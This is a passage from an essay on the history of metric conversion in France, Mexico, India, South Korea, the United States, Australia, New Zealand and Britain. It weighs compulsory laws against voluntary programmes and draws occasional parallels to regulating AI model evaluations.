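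In 1793 the revolutionaries also divided the day into ten hours of a hundred minutes each, but they suspended the scheme after 17 months and it did not recover. Officials blamed the cost of new clocks and the public's confusion. Vera finds these reasons unconvincing, because the metric system faced the same problems and the government persisted with it. He gives more weight to another argument from the time, that telling the hours was not a commercial activity that the police could regulate. Inspectors could test a shop's weights, but they could not find out how a farmer counted the hours. Rules for AI evaluation may meet a similar limit, because a regulator can check whether a developer filed a report before releasing a model far more easily than it can check the informal tests that engineers ran while building it.

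### Mexico: a law ahead of the state

In the 1850s, Mexicans used hundreds of measures of European, Islamic and pre-Columbian origin. Cities and guilds kept their own standards, and the dry measure for maize differed from the one for beans. The law of 1857 set a date after which merchants could use only metric units, ordered the destruction of the old measures and set fines for offenders. It also established a national bureau to carry out the change. When the Austrian archduke Maximilian arrived in 1864 to rule as emperor, Mexico already had a complete metric law, which Austria did not yet have.

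Mexico's law had almost no effect on trade, as Vera describes in an essay for *Metrication status and history*, a page from the US Metric Association (USMA), which campaigns for the metric system. The government had few of the trained inspectors and local offices it needed. Most people could not read, and the school system was too small to teach them decimals. Merchants would need millions of new instruments, but Mexico had no factory to make them and no technicians to adjust the old ones. Civil war and a foreign invasion then took up what resources there were. Metres, litres and kilograms did not appear in markets and homes until the 1890s.

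By then President Porfirio Díaz had a stronger administration and a growing network of railways and telegraph lines. The national bureau could get answers from governors and send inspectors from Mexico City to check them. In 1890 the government began buying official copies of the metre and kilogram from Paris. Congress passed a second compulsory Act in 1895, and enforcement began in 1896, 39 years after the first law. Officials distributed pamphlets that taught the units and presented them as a mark of civilisation.

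Townspeople took up the new measures, but most Mexicans lived in the countryside, where the old ones survived. The revolution that began in 1910 halted the campaign, and in 1917 the government closed the bureau. An economy ministry census of measures in the 1930s found rural people using more than 200 pre-metric units for land, grain and other goods. President Lázaro Cárdenas (1934–1940) launched another campaign, with simpler materials aimed at rural and poorer Mexicans. More of their children were also going to school, where teachers had to teach metric units. The campaign and the schooling together made the metric system the most widely used in the country, about 80 years after the law of 1857.

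The same law applied to town and country, but people changed first in the towns, where inspectors, printed lessons and new scales could reach them. Towns also did more trade with distant buyers, so enforcement was probably not the only cause.

### India: a compulsory law with a ten-year plan

India passed the *Standards of Weights and Measures Act, 1956* (Parliament of India, 1956) in December 1956, nine years after independence. The Act let the government bring it into force at different times for different areas and kinds of business, as long as all of it applied within ten years. In a parliamentary debate that August, a government speaker had predicted a difficult transition of ten to fifteen years (Parliament of India, 1956). India therefore combined compulsory adoption with staged conversion, so its results can't be credited to compulsion alone.

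*Metric Change in India* (Verman and Kaul, 1970) collects accounts by the officials who ran the conversion. They were judging their own work, though the book cautions against assuming that the conversion was as thorough as some passages suggest. Before the conversion, only three or four states had any systematic control of weights and measures. Elsewhere the job might fall to the police, or to ordinary tinsmiths whom the state had authorised to correct weights. Traders had ignored India's earlier laws on uniform measures.

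K. V. Venkatachalam, the civil servant in charge, toured the states to persuade their officials. On his first visit, some treated the idea as a joke and reminded him that not every law was enforced. On the second, they accepted that the central government was serious but expected the reform to fail because of public apathy. On the third, some were angry, which he took as "a sure sign" that his work was starting to have an effect. He said his good relations with the states began then.

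The government prepared in several ways at once:

- **Inspectors.** Planners allowed one inspector for about 2,000 businesses, or 1,000 to 1,200 for the country. Recruits took a three-month course so that they would all test scales in the same way.
- **Money.** The central government covered each state's net costs, half as a grant and half as a loan. Traders paid a small fee when an inspector stamped their weights, and many state departments eventually supported themselves on these fees.
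- **Reference weights.** Government mints made standard weights for the states, and the National Physical Laboratory, which held India's official kilogram and metre, checked the most accurate of them periodically.
- **Law.** The states adopted enforcement acts based on a single model, so that a scale would have to meet the same requirements everywhere.

India introduced decimal coins first, in April 1957. Metric weights became legal in October 1958 in government departments, organised industries and selected areas, including Bombay, Calcutta and Madras. Wherever officials introduced the new weights or measures, they let people keep using the old ones for up to three years. By August 1960, the government was ready to make metric weights compulsory in the first areas that October and to begin an optional period in the others.

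Tyagi objected to this gradual approach. If a market had to change together, he said, the government should educate everyone first and then switch the whole country on one day. Satish Chandra, the deputy minister responsible, replied that India needed about 50 million new weights and nobody could make and distribute them all at once. But the government could equip one area at a time and then give all of that area's traders the same final date, so that each market changed together.

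The optional periods also had problems. Harish Chandra Mathur, another member, recalled an earlier reform in the former state of Jodhpur that reduced the seer, a unit of weight, from 100 tolas to 80. Ghee (clarified butter) cost 6 rupees a seer both before and after the change, so customers got a fifth less for the same money, a price rise of 25%.

Officials tried to prevent this by printing conversion tables in huge numbers. They found that traders often used the conversion as an excuse to overcharge, so they added price tables. A customer could now see that goods priced at 1 rupee a seer should cost 1.07 rupees a kilogram, not 1.20. The states made shopkeepers display the tables until the end of 1966. But the tables also encouraged people to keep thinking in seers, and many shoppers found it easier to learn the kilogram than to convert. Once the new units were compulsory, the government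 changed its message to "Don't compare" and urged people to buy in round metric quantities.

India also resisted the compromise France had tried in 1800 of giving metric units familiar names. Some Indians wanted to call the kilogram a "new seer", but officials insisted on the international names. Schools were slower to change. The officials stressed the importance of education in their accounts, but in the 1960 debate Tyagi and others complained that arithmetic books still taught the old units.

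The ban on old weights covered the whole country from April 1962, a little over five years after the Act. The change in measures of capacity started later and took longer, but Venkatachalam wrote that weights and measures were uniform everywhere by 1964. He attributed this to persuasion and reported that officials had prosecuted very few people, all of them after repeated warnings. But traders also had a strong legal reason to comply, because they knew that the old weights would soon be illegal and that inspectors would check.

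The Indian government achieved this partly by exempting difficult cases. It applied the ten-year limit to trade and daily life but let each factory plan its own conversion, because redesigning products and scrapping machinery would have cost too much. Jute mills could keep packing cloth in bales of 1,000 or 2,000 yards for British and American customers if they also gave the length in metres. When the ten years ended, mechanical and civil engineering were still far from fully converted, and the timber trade and some public works departments were behind schedule. *Rethinking Metrology, Nationalism, and Development in India (1833-1956)* (Velkar, 2018) argues that India changed only once its reformers had adapted the metric system to meet most of the competing demands on it, and these exemptions fit that argument.

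### South Korea: still campaigning after six decades

South Korea officially became metric in 1949, but according to Vera, its government was still launching campaigns in 2008 to put the reform into practice. The government evidently thought the job was unfinished after 59 years, though the campaigns could have been aimed at either a few persistent habits or widespread use of the old units. Vera reports that many countries were still trying to introduce the metric system decades after adopting it in law.

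| Country | First compulsory law | When metric units came into effective use | Gap | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1795 | After 1840 | 45 years | Old names and divisions, abolition in everyday trade, then a new law with a fixed date |
| Mexico | 1857 | 1890s in towns, late 1930s more widely | About 40 and 80 years | War and neglect, then inspectors, pamphlets and schooling |
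| India | 1956 | 1962 to 1964 in trade | 5 to 8 years | Inspectors, new weights, price tables and an overlap of up to three years |
| South Korea | 1949 | Still incomplete in 2008, in the government's view | At least 59 years | Repeated campaigns |

### Do decrees fail, or do governments fail to carry them out?

A sceptic could conclude from the table that the laws failed. In three of the four countries, the government could not call the change complete until about forty years or more after the law was passed, and in Mexico's villages two generations grew up without noticing the law. If people adopt a measure only when they find it useful, trade and schooling may have been enough to bring about the change without a law.

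Supporters of compulsion answer that the laws failed because governments hadn't prepared for them or enforced them. Mexico is their best evidence. Its 1895 Act required much the same as its 1857 law, but by then the government could send out inspectors and obtain official standards, and the towns changed within a few years. India is also evidence for their view. It began with little enforcement and a record of ignored laws, and did better once it had the inspectors and standards that Mexico had lacked under the 1857 law. But India also had some advantages that a government can't always arrange. It had no single national system for people to defend, and many people already counted in tens.

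France fits the answer less well, because the public disliked the system's design as well as the disruption. Better inspectors might have made artisans use metric units on the job, but a metre would still have been hard to divide by three. But the law that took effect in 1840 restored the same decimal divisions and succeeded, so the design cannot have been a permanent obstacle. People may have needed four decades to get used to it, or a government that kept to the date it had set. The French record is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

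Poor preparation doesn't explain the failure of decimal time, since no realistic number of inspectors could have enforced it. If supporters of compulsion can blame any failed decree on too little preparation, no failure would count against compulsion. Their explanation can be tested only if someone says beforehand how much preparation is enough. India's planners did so when they worked out how many inspectors and weights the country needed, and they delayed compulsion in each area while traders got their supplies.

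A government planning compulsory AI evaluation could make the same kind of estimate before it sets a date. It would need to know how many models the law will cover, how long a competent test of each takes, and how many evaluators are independent of the developers. The European Union in effect skipped this step for its high-risk rules and had to postpone them when the technical standards were late. India's list also included standard weights, which an inspector could put on the pan when a trader disputed a finding. AI evaluators do not yet have anything comparable to settle a dispute about a score.

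## The United States and voluntary conversion

In 1821 John Quincy Adams, then US secretary of state, advised Congress not to adopt the metric system. He called it the greatest invention since printing, but he thought no lesson of history was clearer than "the danger of hasty and inconsiderate legislation upon weights and measures".

*A History of the Metric System Controversy in the United States* (1971), published by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), gives Adams's reasons. He believed that a legislator who attacked people's settled habits would probably fail, and France's retreat in 1812 supported this view. He surveyed the 22 states and found that nearly all of them already used much the same measures, so the country had little uniformity to gain. He also doubted that Congress's constitutional power to fix the standard of weights and measures allowed it to replace them all.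 He proposed that Congress obtain accurate copies of the British standards and open talks with Britain, France and Spain about a common system. He thought other nations would adopt the metric system once they had seen people enjoy its benefits for a long time.

### The hope that merit would be enough

Congress returned to the question in 1866. The bill began as a proposal to make the metric system compulsory after a short transition, but the version that reached the floor only permitted metric units. Its sponsors saw this as a first stage. John Kasson's House committee expected merchants and manufacturers to try the system, find it convenient and spread knowledge of it, after which a later Congress could set a date for making it exclusive.

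Senator Charles Sumner, in his speech *The Metric System of Weights and Measures*, promised that the system would "not be forced into use" but would be left for the time being "to its own intrinsic merits". He said a schoolboy could learn it in an afternoon because it needed only twelve new words and ordinary decimal arithmetic. Sumner admitted that even an inferior system had the great advantage of familiarity, and that older people might never change. He relied instead on schools, predicting that "the rising generation will embrace it".

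There is a serious argument for voluntary conversion. People who choose a new measure have a reason to use it properly, and they can wait to switch until their old equipment wears out. The government needs no inspectors, and trades that find the new system unsuitable need not adopt it. Mexico had by then had a compulsory law for nine years, and almost nobody obeyed it.

The 1866 Act made it lawful to use metric units in contracts and court pleadings, and it supplied a table of equivalents so that judges could interpret them. The permission remains in force in the U.S. Code section titled *Metric system authorized*. Companion measures sent metric standards to the states and metric scales to some post offices.

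Kasson's second stage never came. The National Bureau of Standards concluded that legalisation removed whatever urgency the reformers had created. Legalisation also gave opponents perhaps their best argument, that anyone who would benefit from metric units could already use them. Reformers answered that a firm could not practically switch while its competitors kept the old units, but they persuaded few people. In 1893 a Treasury official made the metre and kilogram the legal basis of the yard and pound, but shops and factories continued to use yards and pounds.

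### The engineers and the inch

The usual explanation for the failure of later metric bills is that a public attached to tradition defeated the scientists and exporters who stood for progress. Some Americans were certainly attached to tradition. In the 1880s, one anti-metric society held that the inch descended from a sacred measure built into the Great Pyramid of Egypt.

The historian Stephen Mihm disputes this. He finds that the most important opponents were leading engineers and manufacturers, who were modernisers themselves and had been standardising American industry in inches since the 1860s.

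The inch-based standards at stake included those for screw threads. In the mid-nineteenth century, American machine shops cut threads to their own patterns, so a nut from one shop might not fit a bolt from another. In 1864 William Sellers, a Philadelphia machine-tool maker, proposed a single thread shape and a fixed number of threads per inch for each bolt size, such as 13 for a half-inch bolt. The Navy adopted his system in 1868, and large railways followed. Engineers later agreed on standard pipe threads and rail shapes, also in inches.

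Each of these standards made the next one harder to change. A factory could relabel a half-inch bolt as 12.7 mm, which engineers call a soft conversion, and the bolt would still fit the same nuts. But relabelling would not simplify the set of sizes or give the factory parts in common with metric countries. Those benefits require a hard conversion, which changes the object itself. The nearest bolt in today's main metric series is 12 mm across. Its threads are 1.75 mm apart, compared with 1.95 mm on the half-inch bolt, so it will not screw fully into a half-inch nut.

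By 1900, going metric would have meant replacing an industrial system that worked. Manufacturers would have needed new cutting tools, gauges and patterns, and would have had to keep the old ones to repair machines already in service. If a locomotive ran for thirty years, its owner would need bolts in inch sizes for thirty years after the last inch-based locomotive was built.

The engineers therefore opposed the metric bills on grounds of efficiency, and did so effectively. A bill to adopt the metric system passed in 1896 but then went back to committee. Ten years later Alexander Graham Bell (1906), in *Our Heterogeneous System of Weights and Measures*, urged a House committee to support a narrower bill, which would have required only federal departments to use metric units, from July 1908. That bill also failed.

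Vera (2018), in *Breaking Global Standards*, follows the mechanical engineer Frederick Halsey and the textile industrialist Samuel Dale, two leaders of the opposition to metrication. In 1916 they founded the American Institute of Weights and Measures, which led that opposition for two decades. Halsey was open to other changes and had devised a well-known bonus scheme for paying factory workers. Vera emphasises how skilfully the engineers campaigned in the press and in politics, and Mihm explains why they had so much to defend.

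Mihm's account explains better than the traditionalist one why engineers were among the opponents of metrication. Engineers calculated for a living and should have valued decimals more than most people, so if habit had been the main obstacle, they would have been among the easiest to convert. But industrial standards can't explain every American refusal. Weather forecasters could give temperatures in Celsius without any change to industrial standards, and habit is the more likely reason they don't.

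### A Board with no powers

In 1968 Congress ordered a new study. The National Bureau of Standards reported in 1971 that the country was already gradually adopting the metric system and should convert deliberately. It recommended a ten-year period, a firm government commitment and a central body to coordinate industries' own plans. Any costs would "lie where they fall", so the government would not compensate anyone.

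The US Metric Association's extract *going metric pays off* shows how the Bureau justified a planned conversion. The Bureau asked manufacturers what conversion would cost and how long they would take to recover the money, then compared a planned change with an unplanned one. It also counted a modest improvement in the trade balance as a benefit. Critics, including former members of the study group, accused the Bureau of favouring conversion and neglecting the costs.

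The Senate passed a bill with a ten-year conversion period in 1972, but the House took no action. Further bills failed until Congress dropped the ten-year goal in 1975. The *Metric Conversion Act of 1975* made it national policy to "coordinate and plan the increasing use of the metric system" and established a 17-member US Metric Board to coordinate voluntary conversion.

Congress reserved seats on the Board for people recommended by engineers, scientists, manufacturers, retailers, unions, small businesses, builders, teachers and state governments. The Board could hold hearings, commission research, educate the public, help an industry draw up a conversion programme and recommend new laws. It had "no compulsory powers" and no target date for conversion. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Getting a Better Understanding of the Metric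 System* (1978) that the Board was not supposed to advocate conversion and could only help those who had already decided to convert.

President Gerald Ford (1975), in his *Statement on Signing the Metric Conversion Act of 1975*, presented voluntary conversion as a strength. He argued that a law without public acceptance would have "less than no effect at all" and that American industry was already "miles ahead of official policy". He pointed to drug companies, camera makers and the space industry, which were largely metric. He also described the Act as carrying out the Bureau's findings, although Congress had left out the deadline and the commitment to convert.

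When GAO surveyed Americans about the policy, 42% of small businesses, 30% of building and construction associations and 23% of the public thought that conversion was compulsory. Fewer than a fifth knew what the policy was. Many businesses also believed that their industry would have to convert eventually, and GAO judged that this belief was driving conversion as much as any benefit they saw in it. Some of the "voluntary" uptake of the 1970s was therefore a response to a mandate that did not exist. Such a belief can sustain a change for a while, because each firm that converts makes the next more certain that it must, but it can collapse once people notice that firms that wait face no consequences.

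GAO could not estimate the total cost of national conversion more precisely than "in the billions" of dollars, and it expected consumers to pay. President Ronald Reagan ended the U.S. Metric Board's funding in 1982.

### Why some companies went first

Manufacturers of cars, tractors and earth-moving equipment converted anyway in the 1970s and 1980s, and their suppliers converted with them. These industries depended on the kind of standard parts that earlier engineers had defended. *A Metric for Success* (Carver, 1994) attributes the change to global sourcing. Gary Carver ran NIST's metric programme and wanted the country to convert, but his explanation is plausible. A company that builds the same engine in Illinois and Belgium can use one set of drawings, buy parts in either country and keep one stock of spares. It gets these benefits even if every other company in Illinois keeps using inches.

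Access to foreign customers seems to have mattered less. In GAO's survey of the Fortune 500, the largest American industrial companies, 60% of respondents thought a common measurement language would make trade easier. But over 80% expected no significant change in their own exports or imports, and fewer than 5% saw measurement units as a major deterrent to trade. Respondents thought price, quality and technology mattered more. This casts doubt on one of the benefits in the Bureau's 1971 calculation, but not on the savings from making and buying parts in several countries.

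Some companies published their savings. According to NIST's *Metrication Case Studies*, Caterpillar began converting in 1971 because it had operations in metric countries. It cut its sheet-steel sizes from 74 to 34 and its metal bar sizes from more than 500 to fewer than 200. Smaller inventories and cheaper parts saved it $900,000 to $1 million a year. NIST also reports that Caterpillar's metal costs fell 54%, but that figure may actually refer to the cut in sheet-steel sizes, which was also 54%.

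General Motors began converting to metric in 1973 and reduced the number of fan belt sizes it used from more than 900 to fewer than 100. Standard wire sizes saved it $1.6 million a year, more than it spent annually on going metric.

These figures come from companies that chose to convert, presumably because they expected to gain, so they are weak evidence of what an average firm would have saved. Most of the savings came from reducing the number of sizes, which GAO pointed out a company could also do while still using inches. Conversion gave managers a reason to review the whole list of parts, which they might otherwise have put off.

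Small suppliers had less choice. Research for the Metric Board in 1981 and 1982 found that small businesses typically invested in metric production because a large customer needed metric parts. A workshop that refused faced no fine, but it could lose its main buyer. A large manufacturer could thus choose a unit and require its suppliers to use it, which the Board could not do for the country.

In the late 1970s, some parts of the drinks industry went further toward metric sizes than others. Wine and spirits producers were moving entirely to metric bottles for marketing reasons. The Treasury coordinated that change with the industry and there were final dates, so it resembled a staged conversion more than free choice. After one soft drink producer's metric sizes sold well, several other companies introduced them, usually when they were bringing out new containers anyway. Brewers and dairies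 saw no benefit and kept the old sizes.

Customers did not always benefit from conversion. GAO found that the unit prices of most converted wines and spirits rose by up to 11% more than those of unconverted ones. Changes in bottle size could hide a price increase, as the new seer did in Jodhpur. GAO collected its prices in places with some price control, so they may not represent the whole country.

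Scientists had the simplest reason to change, since they exchanged results with colleagues abroad. Medicine became largely metric, but in 2008 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, was still telling them to weigh children in kilograms to avoid medication errors. Radiation protection has moved more slowly. For over thirty years, professional bodies have recommended using only SI units, but American workers still have to convert between two sets. At a 2017 workshop, some specialists said the lack of an SI-only requirement for the nuclear power industry had discouraged government agencies from changing.

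Firms that sold only to Americans usually had little to gain. Some told the Commerce Department that their customers weren't asking for metric products, or that the benefits would come too late to justify the expense. Carver thought the country had settled into a "dual-system comfort zone". Using two systems cost money, but accountants did not record the cost as a separate item, and no firm could remove it by itself.

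House building shows why voluntary conversion could stall. American builders commonly set the upright timbers of a wall 16 inches apart, so that a board 48 inches wide reaches from the middle of one upright to the middle of another. A board 1,200 mm wide falls 19 mm short, so there is nothing to fix its edge to. Board makers have to wait for builders to change their spacing, and builders have to wait for metric boards. Voluntary conversion worked where one company could collect the benefits itself or make its suppliers follow, but it stalled where the benefits depended on everyone else changing too.

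### The government as customer

In 1988 Congress tried to use federal spending to break this deadlock. An amendment to the 1975 Act named the metric system the "preferred system" for American trade and commerce. It required federal agencies to use metric units in their purchases, grants and other business by the end of the 1992 fiscal year, as far as economically feasible. Agencies could make exceptions where metric use was impractical or likely to cost American firms sales. Private companies remained free to choose. The law resembled the bill Bell had supported 82 years earlier, but added the exceptions, which were an important change.

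Agencies started slowly. GAO's 1990 review, *Metric Conversion*, found that only 6 of 37 agencies had finished their guidelines. In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued Executive Order 12770, which put the Commerce Department in charge and required each agency to appoint a senior official, adopt a transition plan by November 30 and report every year. The order gave nobody outside government a right to enforce it in court.

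By the time of GAO's *Metric Conversion* (1994), the order had led more than 30 agencies to produce some combination of guidelines, transition plans and progress reports. Putting the plans into practice was harder, because the government bought too little of most products to influence how manufacturers made them. The Defense Department and NASA asked for waivers for entire ships and satellites. The agriculture secretary exempted programmes that dealt directly with farmers. Of the 74 oil and gas companies and trade associations that the Interior Department asked about conversion, 72 opposed it. The National Weather Service worked in metric units and converted its data for the public. The Christian Science Monitor's *GAO Report Finds That Metric Conversion in US Is Barely Inching Along* quotes GAO's statement that the government could not succeed by becoming "a metric island in a nonmetric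 nation".

Conversion also stalled for road signs, which would have been one of the metric system's most visible uses. Congress had declared the metric system preferable, but it then barred states from spending federal highway money on converting the signs (GAO, *Highway Signs*, 1995). The Federal Highway Administration, which had also received negative comments from the public, postponed its deadline, and most states put off their plans.

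Federal construction, worth about $40 billion a year, was the main exception. By July 1993 agencies were converting projects worth about $12 billion. GAO attributed this success to the fact that about 95% of building products needed only soft conversion, in which the product stays the same size and only the numbers describing it change. The rest needed hard conversion, a change in the product's actual size, which met resistance even with a large customer paying. As agencies designed more buildings in round metric dimensions, they increasingly asked suppliers for materials to match, and in 1996 Congress amended the law to keep such components from raising the cost of federal buildings.

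### What early standards leave for the law

Sellers wanted bolts to fit, and his standard was a good one. But it limited what Congress could do two generations later, because by then a metric law would have disrupted every factory and railway that relied on his threads. A private standard that spreads early can determine what a later law can change, even if its creator never meant it to.

AI developers are now setting standards of this kind when they choose their own danger thresholds and tests, as the state laws allow. They are likely to build software, train staff and keep records of past models around those choices. If a legislature later prescribes a common method, companies can reasonably object that it makes their old results useless for comparison.

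A benchmark stops being useful much sooner than a locomotive does, so no single test is likely to last as long as the half-inch bolt. Developers could replace the questions every year but keep the same thresholds, reporting format and rules on how many attempts a model gets. A government would find these parts easiest to settle early, before auditors and customers start to depend on each company's own version.

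## Planned conversion in stages: Australia, New Zealand and Britain

When Congress dropped the ten-year goal from its metric bill in 1975, three other English-speaking countries, Britain, New Zealand and Australia, were already working to a target year. Between 1965 and 1970, each had decided on a planned conversion, and each set up a board to coordinate it. All three started from imperial units, and their governments preferred persuasion to penalties. By 1980 most butchers in Australia and New Zealand sold meat by the kilogram, while British butchers still sold it by the pound.

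GAO compared the timetables in 1978, and the Metrication Board (1980), which coordinated Britain's conversion, described the results in its final report.

| Country | Decision | Board first met | Target | Position by 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | May 1965 | May 1969 | 1975 | Much of industry and most packaged food converted, but not loose goods or road signs |
| New Zealand | February 1969 | November 1969 | 1976 | Virtually complete |
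| Australia | June 1970 | July 1970 | 1980 | Virtually complete, with some units still to withdraw |

Britain was the first of the three countries to decide to go metric and the last to finish. Its metrication board did not meet until four years into a ten-year programme, whereas Australia's met within weeks of the law that created it.

### Australia: a fixed end and a negotiated route

In 1968 an all-party committee of the Australian Senate, chaired by Keith Laught, recommended unanimously that the country convert. Australia's Metric Conversion Board later thought the unanimity had mattered a good deal. Its last annual report, part of which appears online as UKMA's *Australian experience*, explains that the inquiry gave the Board an answer when people asked why there had been no referendum. The Board could then get on with planning instead of defending the decision. (UKMA, the UK Metric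 Association, is a campaign group, but the text is the Board's own.)

The Australian Parliament's *Metric Conversion Act 1970* is only a few pages long, and most of it concerns the Board's appointments, pay and meetings. It set no dates and created no offences. The Board could advise the minister and, if he delegated his power to it, make arrangements and agreements, but it could not order a company to do anything. It had hardly more power over companies than the U.S. Metric Board.

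But the Act's stated object was to bring about, progressively, the use of the metric system "as the sole system of measurement of physical quantities". An Australian manufacturer could argue about the date of its conversion but had little reason to hope that the programme would be abandoned. The American Act, by contrast, committed the country only to planning for "increasing use".

The Board divided the economy into sectors and asked the main organisations in each to nominate people to a committee. According to an account reposted on the *METRICSUCKS.COM Message Board*, there were 160 committees, subcommittees and panels. Each sector committee drafted a programme by consensus. The Board sent the draft to as many of the affected firms and groups as it could, reviewed their comments and publicised the agreed plan. It reported that people later challenged very few of the thousands of conclusions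 its committees reached.

The Board also had technical standards rewritten before an industry converted, although standards writers usually wait for a practice to settle. A sawmill can't cut metric timber until someone has decided the sizes. American builders and board makers were stuck waiting for each other over the spacing of wall timbers, the kind of problem these committees existed to solve. Australia's building industry took about two years to convert, and nearly all new work was metric by January 1976.

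### Changing over in a day

The Board liked to give each programme an "M-day", a date on which a whole sector would switch. Before an M-day, firms did business in the old units while they trained staff and ordered equipment. The Board concluded from experience that quick changes usually worked best.

The Bureau of Meteorology switched to Celsius on September 1, 1972, its M-day for temperatures. It gave both Fahrenheit and Celsius for a month beforehand and only Celsius afterward, because it had learned from other countries that people who see both scales keep reading the familiar one. Its public relations officer wrote jingles about "frosty fives" and "fiery forties" to help listeners associate the new numbers with how hot or cold it felt. The Metric Conversion Board (1973) likewise warned readers of a public leaflet not to use imperial units as a "prop" and listed familiar objects to remember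 instead.

Road signs were harder, since a misunderstanding could kill someone. A driver who took a limit of 60 kilometres an hour to mean 60 miles an hour would travel at 97 kilometres an hour. Before the M-day of July 1, 1974, workers put up covered metric signs beside the old ones. By the end of July they had taken down the old signs and uncovered the new ones, converting practically every road sign in the country. The old limits were black numbers on a white rectangle and the new ones had a red circle, so drivers could tell them apart even on a half-converted road.

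*50 years of metric road signs in Australia* (2024), from the British pro-metric blog Metric Views, puts the cost of the publicity campaign at $200,000. The Board also distributed 2.5 million pamphlets through post offices, police stations and motor registries. Kevin Wilks, who wrote the government's 1992 history of the conversion, reports that the slaughter on the roads that opponents had predicted did not happen.

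The authorities allowed some overlap between the two systems. New distance signs on many minor roads carried a small yellow plate with the figure in miles, which stayed up for about a year. Signs for bridge clearances and flood depths kept both units. The Board's rule was to give two figures only where people needed to know both.

| Date | What changed in Australia |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Wool trade |
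| August 1972 | Horse racing |
| September 1972 | Temperatures in weather reports |
| 1973 to 1974 | School teaching, starting with primary schools |
| July 1974 | Road signs and speed limits |
| January 1976 | New building work |
| End of 1976 | Labels on packaged goods |
| 1987 | Property sales |
| 1988 | Remaining imperial units withdrawn from general legal use |

The last entries come from a National Standards Commission chronology that Terry Simpson reposted to a mailing list. They fall after 1981, when the government dissolved the Board. By the Board's own estimate, the country was then more than 90% metric. The conversion therefore took 18 years from the Act to the last legal change, although most Australians probably noticed little change after the first ten.

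The Board spent A$5.955 million in its 11 years, and the federal government gave the states another A$10 million. Nobody established what the change cost private firms. Opponents suggested $2.5 billion, and Wilks accepted that figure for the sake of argument in a passage quoted by Sven, a guest writer on the Metric Maven blog. It came to $179 a person, or about $18 a year for ten years. Wilks thought this small compared with the benefits, but he gave no comparable total for them.

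### How much of it was voluntary?

Wilks called the change "largely voluntary" and wrote that, apart from the Metric Conversion Act, no state or federal government had introduced new legislation to enforce it. The Australian Senate's history page *Select Committee on the Container Method of Handling Cargoes* goes further and claims that "metric was not made compulsory", citing as evidence that Australian pubs still serve pints.

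That Australians still order a "pint" is little evidence that imperial measures stayed in use, because pubs kept the old names for their glasses but rounded the contents to metric amounts. A South Australian "pint", for example, is not an imperial pint. France had done the same in 1800, when it let shopkeepers call a kilogram a pound.

The official record also contradicts Wilks's claim about legislation. Western Australia passed a state law for metrication, the *Metric Conversion Act 1972*. More importantly, according to Britain's Metrication Board, three Australian states first tried voluntary programmes in shops, and legislation followed when these failed because customers were confused and the shops that converted were at a disadvantage. By 1979, most states and territories had prohibited imperial units for weighing, measuring and pricing loose food and goods sold by length or area, and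 some had also banned them from advertisements for these goods.

Australia's own Board agreed, saying that where competition was fierce, a wholly voluntary change prolonged the use of both systems and hurt both traders and customers, even though it "may appear attractive". Once the law required metric units, the Board said, orderly trading followed almost overnight "to the satisfaction of all". The Board was reviewing its own work, so it is not the best judge of whether everyone was satisfied, but it had no obvious motive to invent the failure of the voluntary schemes.

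Wilks may have had a narrower point in mind. He added that, where compulsion was necessary, governments substituted metric units for imperial ones in existing Acts and regulations. A lawyer might not count that as new legislation, but it had the same practical effect on a greengrocer, who could no longer price potatoes by the pound.

| Area | What the parties settled by agreement | What governments closed off |
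|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and building | Dates, sizes, and what to keep in inches for repairs | Imperial versions of many standards and codes |
| Weather and roads | Publicity, and help from the media and motoring groups | Official reports and signs in the old units |
| Packaged goods | Sector plans | Labels without metric sizes, by the end of 1976 |
| Loose food, and goods sold by length or area | Voluntary schemes in three states, which failed | Imperial selling, in most states by 1979 |
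| Remaining uses | Property sales converted in 1987 | General legal use of imperial units, by 1988 |

Both sides can therefore find support in Australia's conversion. Wilks was right that the Board didn't impose decisions on its committees, and firms worked out most of the conversion themselves. The Metric Maven's *Australian Metrication & American Procrastination* quotes Jan Todd, who credited "full legislative backing", and she was right too. Australian firms could choose how and when to convert, but unlike American firms, they could not choose to stay as they were.

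### New Zealand: two dates for the shops

New Zealand's government decided to convert in February 1969 and appointed a Metric Advisory Board to largely complete the conversion by the end of 1976. To make the programme more personal, it named a baby girl, Jeannie Preddey, "Little Miss Metric" and mixed news of her progress with news of the conversion. By the end of 1972, temperatures, road signs and sales of wool and milk were metric.

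In July 1972 a motorists' representative on New Zealand's National Roads Board complained about signs marked only in metric units, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Dual Road Signs*. He wanted signs to show both metric and imperial units for some time to come, which went against the Metric Advisory Board's policy. The roads board asked its signs committee to look into stick-on labels giving distances in miles.

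Most of New Zealand's economy had converted by December 1976, when histories usually say the conversion was complete, and GAO credited the country with meeting its target. The exception was shops selling loose goods. Many of these shops had converted voluntarily, but as the target approached it became clear that others would not. The retail federations then asked the government to make metric units mandatory.

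From April 1, 1978, the regulations required shops to sell, price and advertise goods by metric weight or measure. From June 30, 1979, shops could no longer use any other units. This gave slower shopkeepers 15 months to replace their scales, and those who converted early knew that the rest would have to follow. Most retailers had abandoned imperial units before the second date, apparently without trouble from customers.

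A cut-off date can thus do much of its work before it arrives, leaving few traders for an inspector to chase.

### Britain: the same plan with a weaker commitment

Britain's programme began at the request of manufacturers. In 1965 the Federation of British Industries told ministers that a large majority of its members wanted to go metric. The government answered that over half of Britain's exports went to metric countries. It wanted industry to convert sector by sector until metric became the country's "primary system", and hoped that most of industry would finish by 1975.

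Britain's "primary" left room for a second system, unlike Australia's "sole". The government also announced the policy in a reply to a written parliamentary question, without a public inquiry like Laught's. Conservative MPs later complained that metrication was coming in by stealth. This was unfair in one respect, since metric units had been legal in British trade since 1897, but the government's approach had made the complaint easier to make.

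Britain's Metrication Board, set up in 1969, could coordinate, publicise and inform, but it could not compel anyone. Its terms of reference barred it from campaigning for the metric system. In its final report, the Board complained that successive governments hadn't campaigned for it either, so "no one made a sustained argument for metrication".

Many industries still converted. Makers of electric cable and flat glass changed in 1970, the pharmaceutical trade in 1971, and paint and steel in 1972. The Post Office and the National Health Service followed in 1975, and farming by the end of 1976; school examinations also went metric. These sectors had either a few large organisations that could set a date for everyone or customers who already worked in metric.

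Engineering did less well. The industry planned for 75% of production to be metric by the end of 1975, but early results from a survey of over 800 firms at the end of the decade suggested that more than half was still imperial. Engineers blamed shops, arguing that factories would change faster if the public used metric units every day. That can't be the whole explanation, because American car makers went metric in the 1970s even though their workers still bought groceries by the pound. British engineers also had to keep making imperial spares for old machines.

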